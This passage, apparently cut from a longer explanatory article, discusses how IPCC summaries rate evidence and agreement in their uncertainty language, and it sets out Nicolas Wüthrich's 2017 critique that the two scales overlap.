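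They still do so unevenly. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions attached both ratings to many of its findings, but the 2013 summary on the physical science relied mainly on confidence and likelihood. A confidence level combines the two ratings back into one, so "medium confidence" may describe a few studies that agree or many that do not. A government that wants to fund research needs more studies in the first case, and in the second it needs to know why the existing ones disagree.

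The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich argued in 2017 that the framework has serious conceptual problems even on a charitable reading. One difficulty is that the two scales overlap. Under the 2010 guidance, authors should consider the consistency of the evidence as well as its type, amount and quality, and evidence counts as most robust when several independent lines of it are consistent. A contradiction between two good studies can therefore lower the rating for evidence as well as the rating for agreement. In the painting example, an author might rate the evidence in case B as limited because the experts disagree, and so give the case the same two ratings as a question that hardly anyone has studied.
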